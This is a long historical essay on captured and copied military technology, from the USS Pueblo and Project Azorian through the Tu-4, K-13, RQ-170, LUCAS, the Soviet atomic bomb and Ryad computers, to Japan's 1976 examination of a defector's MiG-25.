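North Korea seized USS Pueblo, a small American intelligence ship, off Wonsan on 23 January 1968. Its forces killed one sailor and held the other 82 crew members for eleven months. The crew had neither the time nor the equipment to destroy everything secret on board. North Korea took manuals, intelligence papers and several types of cipher machine, including the KW-7, which enciphered teleprinter messages, and the KWR-37, which received the Navy's broadcasts to its ships.

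American designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture one of these machines. As with Enigma, security depended on the keys, the secret settings that operators changed regularly. The Navy replaced the keys the ship had carried and kept the same types of machine in service, with modifications. This was reasonable on the assumption that the new keys would stay secret, but the Navy did not know that John Walker, one of its communications specialists, had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union a few months earlier.

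Former Soviet officials have said that equipment from the Pueblo reached Moscow. With both machines and keys, Soviet codebreakers could read American naval messages almost as the intended receivers did. Walker and the men he recruited kept supplying keys until the FBI arrested him in 1985. A Soviet defector said that Soviet codebreakers had read more than a million messages, but outsiders cannot check that figure. Walker also sold technical documents, so Soviet engineers might have managed without the captured machines, though probably more slowly.

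The United States knew it had lost the machines but didn't know that Walker was selling the keys, so it assessed the damage as if the keys were still secure. Some writers have suggested that Moscow encouraged the seizure of the Pueblo to get machines that matched Walker's keys. The timing fits, but nobody has produced good evidence for this.

North Korea could not have hidden its capture of the Pueblo, and it wanted publicity. It used the crew in propaganda and obtained a signed American apology, which the American negotiator disowned as he signed it. The ship is now a museum in Pyongyang. The Soviet Union got most of the secret benefit from the capture.

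### Project Azorian and the case against it

Less than two months after the Pueblo's capture, the Soviet missile submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific, about 1,560 miles north-west of Hawaii, with 98 men on board. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American listening posts picked up the sounds of the accident and a Navy submarine then photographed the wreck. The Soviet navy searched for K-129 but never found it. It knew the submarine was full of secrets, but believed no one could reach a wreck some 16,500 feet down. The deepest submarine salvage until then had been from 245 feet.

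Project Azorian was the CIA's plan to raise the K-129. In May 1974 William Colby, the CIA's director, sent the White House an updated assessment of the wreck's value. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the United States Intelligence Board (Colby)*, he singled out the cipher materials, the nuclear warhead and the missile system. According to Bennett (2024), in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*, Soviet officials had probably changed their codes as soon as the submarine disappeared. A working cipher machine might still have helped American codebreakers, who had failed for years to read enciphered Soviet messages. They hoped to learn how the machine worked, as the Poles had with Enigma.

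The CIA built a huge ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, to lower a claw on three miles of pipe, grip a 132-foot section of the submarine and lift it into a hidden well in the ship's hull. The billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name to a cover story about deep-sea mining. Officials at first gave the operation a 10 per cent chance of success, according to *Project Azorian*, in which Aid, Burr and Blanton (2010) published the CIA's partly declassified history. By June 1974 project managers put the odds above 40 per cent, according to a government memo cited in Gizmodo's *That Time The CIA And Howard Hughes Tried To Steal A Soviet*.

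In 1972 the deputy secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the head of the Navy and the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency all recommended cancelling the project because of its cost and political risk, and because they thought the CIA was overrating what it would learn. Their doubts deserve weight because they would have used much of the intelligence. Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, persuaded President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger to continue.

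The government approved the project's funding in stages, which helped it survive. ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomats, quotes William McAfee, a State Department official who handled the project's papers. He recalled that the project began as a $28 million research programme and won approval step by step until the cost reached between $300 million and $400 million. He thought officials would have asked more questions if they had seen that price at the start.

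The final cost is uncertain because the CIA removed the figures from its history. In January 1975 the deputy secretary of defense spoke of $250 million, most of it already spent. Aid and colleagues cite estimates of up to $500 million, and ADST gives about $800 million. The lowest figure comes from a meeting of officials who oversaw the project, but it may leave out costs that the later estimates include.

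### The partial lift of August 1974

The ship reached the site on 4 July 1974, the day after Nixon left a summit in Moscow. Two Soviet vessels watched it for much of the month, one from as close as 200 yards. The crew stacked crates on the helicopter deck to prevent a landing and prepared to destroy secret material if Soviet sailors came aboard.

Lifting began on 1 August. The claw had risen more than 6,700 feet when two of its arms snapped and nearly 100 feet of the submarine fell back to the seabed. According to Robarge (2012), in *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*, the arms broke because the crew had pressed the claw down with an extra million pounds of weight to get through a harder seabed than expected, and because the steel in the arms was very strong but brittle in the cold. The crew secured the remaining wreckage inside the ship on 8 August. The Soviet tug left around when the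 wreckage came aboard.

Published accounts differ on whether the CIA recovered a third of the submarine or a tenth of it, mostly because they measure against different lengths. The recovered piece was about 38 feet long, a little under a third of the section the CIA was trying to lift and about an eighth of the whole 324-foot submarine.

### The press leak and the abandoned second attempt

The CIA wanted to recover the rest of the submarine in an operation code-named Matador. At a meeting on 22 January 1975, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1975), the Defense Intelligence Agency opposed a second attempt because it expected minimal gain, and the State Department thought the risks had grown. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, said he could not have justified $250 million for the expected gain, but that only $25 million or $30 million more would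 finish the job. He was right to compare the remaining cost with the remaining gain, but a project that repeats this reasoning at every stage can end up costing more than anyone would have approved at the outset.

By then the secret was already leaking, more because of the CIA's efforts to contain a suspected loss than because of the burglary that prompted them. In June 1974 burglars had broken into a Hughes office in Los Angeles, and a document about the project seemed to be missing. The CIA told the FBI what the thieves might have, the FBI told the Los Angeles police, and the police told an intermediary who was offering to sell the stolen papers back. Reporters got the story as a result. Robarge notes that the document had apparently never left the building. A security guard found it and later destroyed it.

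The Los Angeles Times printed a garbled version of the story on 7 February 1975. Colby persuaded other journalists to hold back, but the columnist Jack Anderson told the story on national radio on 18 March. Soviet officials may have known earlier. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that a Soviet naval attaché told an American officer at a party in December 1974, "If you go back there it would mean war." According to the article, there is a slight possibility that ciphers betrayed by the Walker ring had helped the Soviets find out, but rumours from the Los Angeles police were a likelier source.

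President Ford and his advisers met on 19 March to decide what to say. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records that James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, wanted to confirm the bare facts. He called the operation "a major American accomplishment" and thought that everyone would treat a refusal to comment as confirmation. Colby reminded the group of the U-2, the American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down in 1960. President Eisenhower had publicly taken responsibility for the flight, and a summit in Paris had collapsed. Colby did not want to put Moscow "under such pressure to respond", and his view prevailed. Unredacted (2012) points out that the policy of better relations with Moscow was already under strain at home at the time.

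Colby distinguished what the Soviet government knew from what it had to admit to knowing. On 29 March Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, delivered a private note that cited only press reports, claimed the wreck as Soviet property and asked about the bodies of the crew. Kissinger (1975), in *Soviet Query on Submarine Salvage*, advised Ford against any written confirmation, because Moscow could keep it and use it whenever it liked. He planned to tell Dobrynin that the United States would neither confirm nor deny anything. Dobrynin (1975), in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin, 'Record of a Conversation'*, recorded a much stronger statement on 3 April, an assurance that the United States would conduct no operations involving Soviet submarines, then or later. Preparations for Matador continued for another two months.

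Moscow never publicly protested as it had over the U-2. American silence probably helped, but Soviet leaders also had their own reasons for keeping quiet. In an analysis from that April, quoted by Gizmodo, the CIA pointed out that a protest would have meant admitting that the Soviets had lost the submarine, failed to find it and then missed the salvage.

American silence could not protect the second mission, because the Soviet navy could act without an American admission. A Soviet tug had been over the wreck since 28 March. Clements and Colby had both turned against going back by the time the committee met again on 5 June, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1975) for that meeting. Kissinger called the plan "clearly illegal". Colby answered that the Soviets had once raised a British submarine and put it into their own fleet, and Kissinger replied that this only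 showed they had got away with it. Kissinger warned in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that another vessel could disable the recovery system by bumping into the ship. Ford ended the project on 16 June.

### What the CIA recovered

Colby gave the clearest public account of what was lost. In the French edition of his memoirs, which CIA censors did not control, he wrote that the missiles, guidance equipment, transmitters and codes had all fallen back to the seabed. Bennett quotes him as calling these "all the things the CIA had hoped to gain". Colby had defended the project in office and had little reason to understate its results. The table compares the 1974 assessment with what has since become public.

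| Target | Expected value in 1974 | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher machines and materials | Very high, and a major reason for the project | Lost, according to Colby |
| Nuclear warheads and related documents | Extremely high | Missile warheads lost, but at least two nuclear torpedoes recovered |
| Ballistic missile | High | Lost |
| Navigation and missile fire control | Low for most navigation equipment, high for fire control | Fire control system lost |
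| Sonar and other naval equipment | Modest for most items | Some sonar equipment recovered |

The torpedoes are the strongest evidence that the mission produced something useful. Russian experts concluded in 1993 that the Americans had recovered at least two with nuclear warheads, and the CIA's own history mentions plutonium contamination from damaged torpedoes. The ship also brought up the submarine's bell and the bodies of six crewmen, whom the Americans buried at sea. The CIA gave Russia a film of the burial in 1992.

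The CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* calls the operation one of the agency's greatest intelligence coups and says it contributed significantly to American understanding of Soviet strategic forces. The CIA's *Project AZORIAN*, a museum page, repeats the praise but acknowledges that the operation did not meet all its intelligence objectives. Robarge, writing in the CIA's journal, agreed with two outside historians that it had failed in its primary mission. Ronald Spiers, who later ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, thought raising such an old submarine was a waste of money. Tom Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, compared the operation to the Bay of Pigs, the CIA's failed invasion of Cuba, and found a Navy proposal to inspect the wreck with a deep-sea submersible more convincing.

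Kissinger's memo to Ford is better evidence for the CIA's side than anything the agency has published. Kissinger had long supported Azorian, but he was writing in secret and recommending an end to the project. He told Ford that study of the recovered part had been "of such significance" that it helped justify planning a second mission. The CIA probably learned something worthwhile about Soviet nuclear torpedoes but missed most of what it had spent the money to get. Whether the torpedoes were worth hundreds of millions of dollars depends on findings that remain classified.

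The CIA has acknowledged holding about 128,000 documents on the project, and Bennett reports that it still withholds the vast majority. In 1975 a journalist asked the agency for records of its efforts to suppress the story. It answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, a reply now known as the Glomar response. An American appeals court upheld the continued secrecy in 1981. The judges thought that the CIA either still had something to hide or did not want its adversaries to learn that it had nothing.

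## Engineering histories of weapons and computers that were copied

The CIA wanted to understand the equipment aboard the K-129, not to copy it. A state that wants to build a rival's equipment also needs materials, machine tools and workers who can make every part, and a finished sample provides none of these. States have still copied bombers, missiles, drones, nuclear weapons and computers, but only some of them caught up with the country whose technology they copied.

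### The B-29 bomber and the Tu-4

The Soviet Union built very few heavy bombers during the Second World War. By spring 1945 it had as many as 15,000 working military aircraft but only about 32 usable four-engined bombers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. It had asked the United States for B-29s under Lend-Lease, the American programme for supplying arms to allies, and the United States had refused. On 29 July 1944 a B-29 named Ramp Tramp made an emergency landing at Vladivostok after a raid on Japanese-held Manchuria. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, so it interned the crew and kept the aircraft. Two more B-29s landed there that year, and a fourth crashed nearby.

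Soviet test pilots flew the B-29 Ramp Tramp in January 1945 after studying it with an English dictionary and the manuals they found on board. On 22 June Stalin ordered an exact copy and cancelled a long-range bomber that Andrei Tupolev was designing. Tupolev, whom Stalin had imprisoned in the 1930s, had to lead the new project. His teams took apart one aircraft, the General H. H. Arnold Special. They kept another, the Ding How, on the ground as a reference and used Ramp Tramp for flight tests and training.

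The teams measured and photographed some 105,000 parts and worked out what each was made of. About a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings. Tupolev then divided the work among 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. Each ministry involved appointed a senior official, who had to explain any late or faulty part to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief.

Stalin insisted on an exact copy of the B-29 because changing one part could force changes to many others. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) explains that the aluminium skin could not be copied exactly, because the standard American sheet was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick and Soviet mills worked in metric sizes. A thicker sheet would add weight and a thinner one would lose strength, so engineers had to calculate what each panel could bear. They used sheets between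 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick and kept the finished aircraft within 1 per cent of the B-29's weight.

The designers also chose not to copy the engines. Soviet factories had built engines under licence from Wright, the American maker of the B-29's engines, and had developed those designs further. Tupolev used one of the resulting engines, the ASh-73TK, which was slightly more powerful than the B-29's but at first overheated and suffered propeller failures. Soviet cannon replaced the American machine guns. The gun control system, which used analogue computers to aim turrets away from the gunners' positions, was probably the hardest to copy. To Tupolev's surprise, a team under I. I. Toropov succeeded. Soviet industry could not make the huge tyres for the landing gear, so agents bought them as war surplus in the West.

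The Soviets reproduced even a repair patch when they copied the B-29. A popular story treats this as mindless copying, but Leonid Kerber, who worked closely with Tupolev, told Smithsonian magazine's author that such details protected the team from police accusations of disobeying Stalin. Much of what is known about the project comes from Kerber, who naturally emphasised Tupolev's skill. The magazine's account also draws on newly declassified documents and, according to CBS News, a 12-year investigation by the Smithsonian's air museum.

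The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing's B-29 had first flown in 1942, about two years after the US Army ordered prototypes in 1940. Copying the B-29 therefore took about as long as designing it, but it let an industry with little experience of such aircraft match Boeing's pace, with less risk that the design would fail.

Soviet factories built about 845 Tu-4s. By 1950 the air force had nine regiments with 32 bombers each, and in October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a test. But the Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight, and jet fighters were shooting down B-29s over Korea. Boeing had already flown a jet bomber, the B-47, in December 1947. Tupolev flew his, the Tu-16, in April 1952. Measured by first flights, the Soviet Union was between four and five years behind the United States with both the Tu-4 and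 the Tu-16.

The project still had lasting benefits. Soviet factories learned to make new alloys, plastics and electronics, and the rocket designer Sergei Korolev later used Tupolev's way of managing suppliers in the space programme. Tupolev had believed that his cancelled bomber could beat the B-29 in range and payload, but Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the design as behind schedule and lacking essential bombing and navigation equipment. Copying was probably the quicker way to get a usable bomber.

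### The Sidewinder missile and the K-13

The Sidewinder is a small American air-to-air missile that steers towards the heat of a jet's exhaust. A spinning mirror in its nose focuses infrared light on a heat-sensitive cell, and fins turn the missile towards the point where it should meet the target. Bill McLean, an engineer at a Navy test station in California, sketched the idea in 1947. The first 12 test missiles all missed, and the Navy did not bring the Sidewinder into service until 1956. Its great strength was its simplicity. Tom Amlie, who worked on the project, says in Air & Space Magazine's *Sidewinder* that it had only seven vacuum tubes and five moving parts in flight.

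Taiwanese pilots first used Sidewinders in combat on 24 September 1958, against Chinese MiG-17s. During that week's fighting, one missile struck a MiG without exploding, and the Chinese pilot landed with it still in his aircraft. Another fell into a muddy rice field, according to Missilery.info. The Soviet Union persuaded China to share what it had recovered, and on 28 November its government ordered a copy. About 2,000 pieces arrived from China, many damaged.

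Toropov, who had copied the B-29's gun control, led the design of the missile, which became the K-13. His engineers could not make the Sidewinder's rocket fuel, so they used a weaker Soviet one. They could not copy the heat seeker directly either, so two institutes designed competing versions and the better one went into the missile. The first missiles were launched in March 1959 without working guidance. A guided missile flew in October. After successful trials against pilotless MiG-15s, the government ordered mass production in February 1960, 14 months after the order to copy the missile.

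Air & Space Magazine gives a different account of the K-13's origin, in which Soviet engineers worked from stolen plans and copied even the part numbers. A Swedish colonel, Stig Wennerström, did pass Sidewinder information to Moscow. But the Soviet order came two months after the fighting, which suggests that the captured missiles started the project, and Soviet accounts agree. Stolen documents may have helped later with parts that engineers could not work out from damaged samples.

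The K-13 was so similar to the Sidewinder that the two missiles' parts were interchangeable. Pilots had to fire either missile from behind a target that was not turning hard, and the K-13 was less reliable. By the time the Soviet Union was making the K-13 in quantity, the US Navy was developing a Sidewinder with a cooled seeker that could detect fainter heat. In 1982 a Sidewinder that could attack from any direction, which no version of the K-13 could do, hit with more than 80 per cent of shots over Lebanon and the Falklands.

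Soviet missile designers eventually caught up by developing missiles of their own. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer at the Vympel missile bureau, compared the captured Sidewinder to a university course in missile construction. In the 1980s the Soviet Union introduced the R-73, which a pilot could aim by turning his head. Western air forces tested it after German reunification and found that in close combat it could outmatch the Sidewinders they were using.

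The next American missile the Soviets captured was less useful to them. They obtained samples of the Sparrow, a larger radar-guided missile, and in November 1967 ordered a copy called the K-25. According to *Rocket K-25 ("product 370")*, an account on an aviation history forum, the Soviets had by then been developing their own equivalent, the K-23, for almost four years. The copy was expected to carry less technical risk and to lighten the armament of the new MiG-23 fighter. But Soviet missile engineering had improved greatly since 1958, and the air force adopted the K-23 instead.

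Other countries had more trouble with the K-13 than the Soviet Union had with the Sidewinder, even though Moscow gave them production documents. Soviet specialists visited Czechoslovakia to help prepare for licensed production, but every missile missed in the first test firings, and engineers had to correct the faults. Moscow authorised the transfer of documents to China in 1961, but China did not complete tests of its own version until 1967, after relations had broken down and Soviet advisers had left. The documents evidently could not replace experienced engineers, although political upheaval in China also slowed the work.

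### The RQ-170 drone

On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone with a flying-wing design. The CIA had been using it to watch Iran. State television soon showed the aircraft almost intact, with banners hiding its underside.

American officials said that the operators had lost control of the drone through a malfunction. Iran said that its electronic warfare unit had brought it down. An Iranian engineer gave the Christian Science Monitor a more detailed version:

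1. Iranian forces jammed the radio link between the drone and its operators, which made the drone switch to automatic flight and head for home.
2. They then transmitted false satellite navigation signals, so that the drone calculated the wrong position.
3. The drone landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. The ground was at a slightly different height, which damaged the underside.

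Researchers at the University of Texas misled a small civilian drone in a similar way in 2012, so the basic method works. Misleading an RQ-170 would have been much harder, because American military receivers use encrypted signals and an aircraft can also track its own movement with onboard sensors. The captured RQ-170's good condition fits a controlled landing but does not prove that Iran controlled it, since a drone that had lost contact might have glided down fairly gently on its own.

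President Obama said on 12 December that the United States had asked for the drone back. Iran's defence minister, Ahmad Vahidi, replied that it was now Iranian property and that Washington should apologise for violating Iranian airspace. American officials had reportedly considered sending a team to recover or destroy the drone but judged that a raid inside Iran could start a war.

In May 2014, Iran displayed what it called a copy of the RQ-170 drone beside the original. Some outside observers thought the copy looked like a mock-up. Iran said in November that a copy had flown. In October 2016 it showed a smaller armed drone, the Saegheh, which had a similar outline but no air intake at the front, suggesting that it had a propeller instead of the RQ-170's jet engine. Iran has since shown jet-powered versions and released footage that it said showed its drones bombing Islamic State targets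 in Syria.

Better evidence came on 10 February 2018, when an Iranian drone of this family flew from Syria into Israel. An Israeli helicopter shot it down, and Israel recovered the wreckage. Tomer Bar, a senior Israeli air force officer, said the drone was advanced and imitated Western technology. Its flight showed that Iran had used the captured aircraft's shape to build a drone that could cross a defended border. Two months later Israel said the flight path and recovered parts showed that the drone carried explosives and was on an attack mission. In 2021 the Israeli defence minister said instead that it was meant to deliver explosives to militants in the West Bank.

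The wreckage did not establish how closely Iran had copied the RQ-170's most valuable features. A flying wing reflects less radar energy than a conventional aircraft, but low radar visibility also depends on the coatings, the accuracy of every joint and how the engine is installed. Israel said it had tracked the drone from launch, which suggests the drone was fairly visible, although Israeli forces were already watching the base it came from.

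Iran claimed to have extracted data from the captured drone and broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory. Such data could have taught Iranian engineers about American surveillance but would not have enabled them to build the sensors. Iran had its own drone industry before 2011 and gained a useful airframe design from the capture. It has not shown an engine, a sensor or stealth performance comparable to the original's.

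### The Shahed-136 and LUCAS

The United States has in turn copied an Iranian drone, the Shahed-136. It has a propeller and a triangular wing, flies to a programmed point and explodes on impact. Russia has used thousands of them against Ukraine, including a version called Geran-2 that it builds with Iranian designs and help. SpektreWorks, a company in Arizona, reverse-engineered recovered Shaheds to make a practice target for American air defence crews, according to Sandboxx. That target became the basis for a weapon called LUCAS.

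LUCAS copies the Shahed-136 less closely than the word "clone" suggests. SpektreWorks has published few details of it, but Parsch (2025), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, thinks it is most likely an armed version of the company's FLM 136 target drone. The FLM 136 weighs up to 81.5 kilograms and has a range of more than 650 kilometres, whereas the Shahed-136 weighs about 200 kilograms and Iran claims a much longer range for it. American engineers seem to have kept the Shahed's shape and the idea of a cheap long-range weapon, but built a smaller aircraft with their own electronics.

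SpektreWorks showed LUCAS publicly in July 2025. US Central Command announced a unit in the Middle East to operate it that December, and the drone first flew in combat on 28 February 2026, in American and Israeli strikes on Iran. That was seven months after the public showing, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). The whole project took longer, but how much longer is unknown because the date when American engineers obtained their first Shahed is not public.

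According to DroneXL, a LUCAS drone costs about $35,000, so 57 of them cost about as much as one $2 million Tomahawk cruise missile. The drones are much slower and carry far smaller warheads. American forces used the two weapons together in the February strikes, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026), so the results are poor evidence of what LUCAS achieved alone. Iran responded by firing a barrage of the original Shaheds at an American naval headquarters in Bahrain.

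The Pentagon was satisfied enough with LUCAS to plan mass production. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported in March that Pentagon leaders had described the drone as indispensable in the war. Officials about to buy a weapon in quantity have a reason to praise it, but the decision shows they valued low cost enough to adopt a less advanced rival's idea. The United States could already make better drones than the Shahed but had lacked a comparably cheap one in service.

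### The Soviet atomic bomb

Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, but not a bomb to examine. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, passed a detailed description to a Soviet courier in June 1945, before the Americans had tested the bomb. By October, Soviet intelligence had compiled a report on the bomb's materials, dimensions and workings. Beria, who supervised the atomic project as well as the Tu-4, wanted the first Soviet bomb to follow the American design because it was known to work.

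A plutonium bomb uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. Soviet physicists learned from the stolen description how the bomb's layers fitted together, but they had to repeat calculations and experiments in case it contained mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. Soviet industry also had to find uranium, purify graphite, build reactors and separate the plutonium. The first small Soviet reactor began working in December 1946, and a production reactor followed in June 1948. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, although the CIA had judged in July that mid-1953 was the most probable date.

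Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project vary. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that several spies had together saved it at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway later estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence on the American design, which would mean the intelligence saved two or three years at most. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, confirmed in the 1990s that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one. His team also designed its own bomb, which was lighter and nearly twice as powerful, and tested it in 1951.

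How much time the spying saved depends on which part of the project was slowest. Suppose designing a bomb takes *D* years, producing the plutonium takes *P* years, and both start together. The bomb is ready after whichever is longer. If *D* is six years and *P* is four, a stolen design that cuts *D* to three saves two years, because the builders still have to wait for plutonium. If *D* was already less than four years, the stolen design saves nothing. Holloway and others regard uranium supply as the main constraint on the Soviet timetable, which favours the lower estimates of time saved. But spies also reported on reactors and on the choice of plutonium, so they may have shortened *P* as well.

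Soviet teams also found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and Khariton recalled Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific director, saying that this saved about a year. The Soviet Union had capable physicists and a weapons programme before Fuchs described the plutonium bomb, and the stolen secrets mainly let them avoid dead ends and commit resources earlier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) attributes to CIA analysts the view that stolen nuclear secrets led to the Soviet bomb, which overstates the secrets' role.

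The Soviet Union had five bombs of the first type ready by early 1950, when the United States had hundreds of weapons. Soviet physicists then caught up in design through their own work, and in November 1955 the Soviet Union dropped a hydrogen bomb they had designed.

### The IBM System/360 and the Soviet bloc's computers

IBM announced the System/360 in April 1964 as a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Until then, customers who bought a larger machine often had to rewrite their software. The problem was worse in the Soviet Union, because separate institutes designed incompatible machines and factories supplied little software with them.

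In December 1967 the Soviet government approved a common family of computers, and by the end of 1969 it had settled on IBM's System/360 as the model. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project, which Western analysts called Ryad. The alternative was to work with the British firm ICL, which could have supplied documents and training. IBM would not cooperate, but its system had far more software, and East German engineers were already copying it.

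Soviet-bloc engineers mainly copied how IBM's computers behaved. IBM published manuals that defined what each instruction should do, and the engineers designed circuits that produced the same results. They could then adapt IBM's operating systems and use many programs written for its machines. (Distillation also reproduces behaviour, though from a model's answers instead of a manual.) Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who wanted tighter export controls, told Congress that Ryad computers were "entirely copied from US designs". That was roughly true of the instructions and software but much less true of the hardware, which used Soviet-bloc parts.

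Engineers finished the first Ryad machines in 1972, about seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360. By then IBM was selling the System/370. The second Ryad generation followed the System/370 in the late 1970s, again about seven years behind. Over almost three decades the participating countries built more than 15,000 Ryad computers, so the project succeeded in supplying compatible machines in quantity.

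Perle's estimate was more alarming. He said the Soviet Union had acquired enough Western technology to cut the American lead in computers and microelectronics from ten or twelve years in the mid-1960s to three to five in 1984. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with the BESM-6, a fast scientific computer completed by Sergei Lebedev's institute in the mid-1960s, which was only a few years behind the best American machines. Perle may have meant the Soviet industry as a whole, whose production and reliability lagged far behind its best designs.

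Lebedev opposed copying IBM because the copier would always be following a design that IBM was already replacing. The decision to copy moved engineers and factories away from the Minsk and Ural computers, and domestic work on general-purpose machines shrank. Lebedev's institute continued with its own designs, mostly for scientific and military users. Factories kept making the BESM-6, a good domestic design, for two decades, but they built only about 350, so it reached few customers.

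No one can test whether a domestic computer family would have done better. Soviet designers would have had to write far more software, and poor components would have limited any machine they built. Arena's *Stealing Like a State* describes how Soviet chip factories had extensive intelligence on Western designs but suffered many defects and could not make transistors small enough. Adopting the System/360 did little to fix this. It gave the Soviet bloc a large supply of usable software, but the bloc gave up much of its control over how its computers developed.

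### Comparing the copies

The dates in the table mark different milestones, because a bomber can fly long before its factory works properly and a bomb needs only one successful test.

| Original and copy | Acquired | First working copy | Main changes or new work | Number built | Did the copier catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-29, Tu-4 | July 1944 | May 1947 | Engines, guns, thickness of metal | About 845 | No, it stayed four to five years behind in bombers |
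| Sidewinder, K-13 | September 1958 | October 1959 | Rocket fuel and heat seeker | Thousands | Not with the copy, but later with the R-73 |
| RQ-170, Iranian drones | December 2011 | November 2014 by Iran's account, February 2018 at the latest | Size and engine, probably sensors and stealth | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Shahed-136, LUCAS | Date not public | On show July 2025, in combat February 2026 | Smaller airframe, American electronics | Unknown | The United States was already ahead in most drones |
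| American plutonium bomb, Soviet bomb | June to October 1945 | August 1949 | A new plutonium industry | Five by early 1950 | Yes in design, through its own work |
| IBM System/360, Ryad | From 1964, mainly through publications | 1972 | Circuits and other hardware | More than 15,000 | No |

Simple systems are quicker to copy because they have fewer parts that the copier's factories may be unable to make. Copying the Sidewinder required new fuel and a new seeker, and two institutes could work on the seeker at once. A large workforce can make up for complexity, as the Tu-4 showed, but only if the copier can make or obtain the parts. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Each has close to 100,000 components, about as many as the B-29, but tiny errors in the machine's mirrors or alignment spoil the chips. Arena cites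 a Reuters report from December 2025 that Chinese engineers had assembled a prototype with parts from older ASML machines. ASML took 15 years to get from a first prototype to reliable production.

Cheap systems usually use ordinary materials and engines that many firms can supply. Their makers can also lose a few in testing and accept a copy that performs worse than the original. An RQ-170 with poor stealth loses much of its purpose, but slightly slower Shaheds are still useful if the buyer can launch enough of them.

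Documents save the copier from guessing why the designer chose a material or how accurate a part must be. They helped most when the copier lacked a design, and did little for a country that lacked plutonium or good chips. The Ryad computers are the closest of these cases to a stolen AI model because their users could run the owner's software without rewriting it. Those users ran it on slower and less reliable machines, as a captor short of good chips would have to run a stolen model.

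## Diplomatic records of equipment returned, kept or destroyed

The Soviet Union kept the B-29s that it copied, and Iran refused to return the RQ-170. Other states have returned a rival's equipment, and some have destroyed it. Diplomatic papers are the best evidence on these choices because they show governments bargaining over equipment while one of them still held it. The most complete papers concern the MiG-25 that landed in Japan in 1976.

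### Japan's conditions for examining the MiG-25

On 6 September 1976 Lieutenant Viktor Belenko broke away from a training flight in the Soviet Far East and landed his MiG-25 at Hakodate, a civilian airport in northern Japan. The news digest *MiG-25 Pilot Defects* (1976) reports that he evaded two Japanese fighters, overran the runway and fired two pistol shots to keep airport workers away. He asked the police to cover the aircraft with canvas because it contained military secrets. President Ford granted him asylum and left Japan to decide what to do with the aircraft.

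Moscow demanded the pilot and the aircraft at once. Japan answered that the pilot, Belenko, had violated its airspace and that it needed the MiG as evidence. This gave Japan a reason to hold and inspect the aircraft without claiming to own it, though it had little need for metal samples or radar measurements to investigate a border violation.

Officials were franker in private. On 8 September Thomas Shoesmith, who was then running the American embassy in Tokyo, discussed the aircraft with the foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa. Shoesmith's cable, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* files, records that Miyazawa called the MiG a "jackpot". The Japanese side wanted to help but set three conditions:

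- The public must not see the American role.
- Japan must act as a responsible, independent government and avoid provoking the Soviet Union.
- The aircraft must eventually go back, although Japanese officials had not agreed when.

Shoesmith pressed for three Japanese-American civilians from the US Defense Department to join the Japanese survey team as a modest start. They would presumably have attracted less notice than other Americans. In Washington the same day, Philip Habib, a senior State Department official, told a Japanese diplomat that the delay in giving Americans access puzzled and worried the highest levels of the US government.

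Japan's arrangements for hiding the American role in dismantling the MiG-25 were not very convincing. *A Very Japanese Arrangement to Dismantle a Soviet MiG-25* (Nabar, 2018) quotes an American diplomat who recalled that the Japanese said they lacked the expertise to take the aircraft apart and would have to hire a contractor, which was the US Air Force.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Ford directly. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an adviser to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, drafted a reply that defended the decision on asylum but did not address Brezhnev's point about access to the aircraft. In a covering note held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, Sonnenfeldt explained that access was a matter for Washington and Tokyo alone. In the draft, Ford would tell Brezhnev that he could not properly comment on matters between Japan and the Soviet Union. Japan therefore took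 most of the public blame for an examination that the United States wanted at least as much as Japan did.

### The examination at Hakodate and Hyakuri

Japanese specialists began work on 8 September, and an American team of 11 joined them at Hakodate on the 19th. The Americans had planned five days of work while crews disarmed and dismantled the aircraft. According to Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reports in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, they intended to cut metal samples, take X-rays and clay impressions, measure the wings and photograph everything in detail. On 24 September an American C-5 transport carried the MiG to Hyakuri, a Japanese air base north-east of Tokyo.

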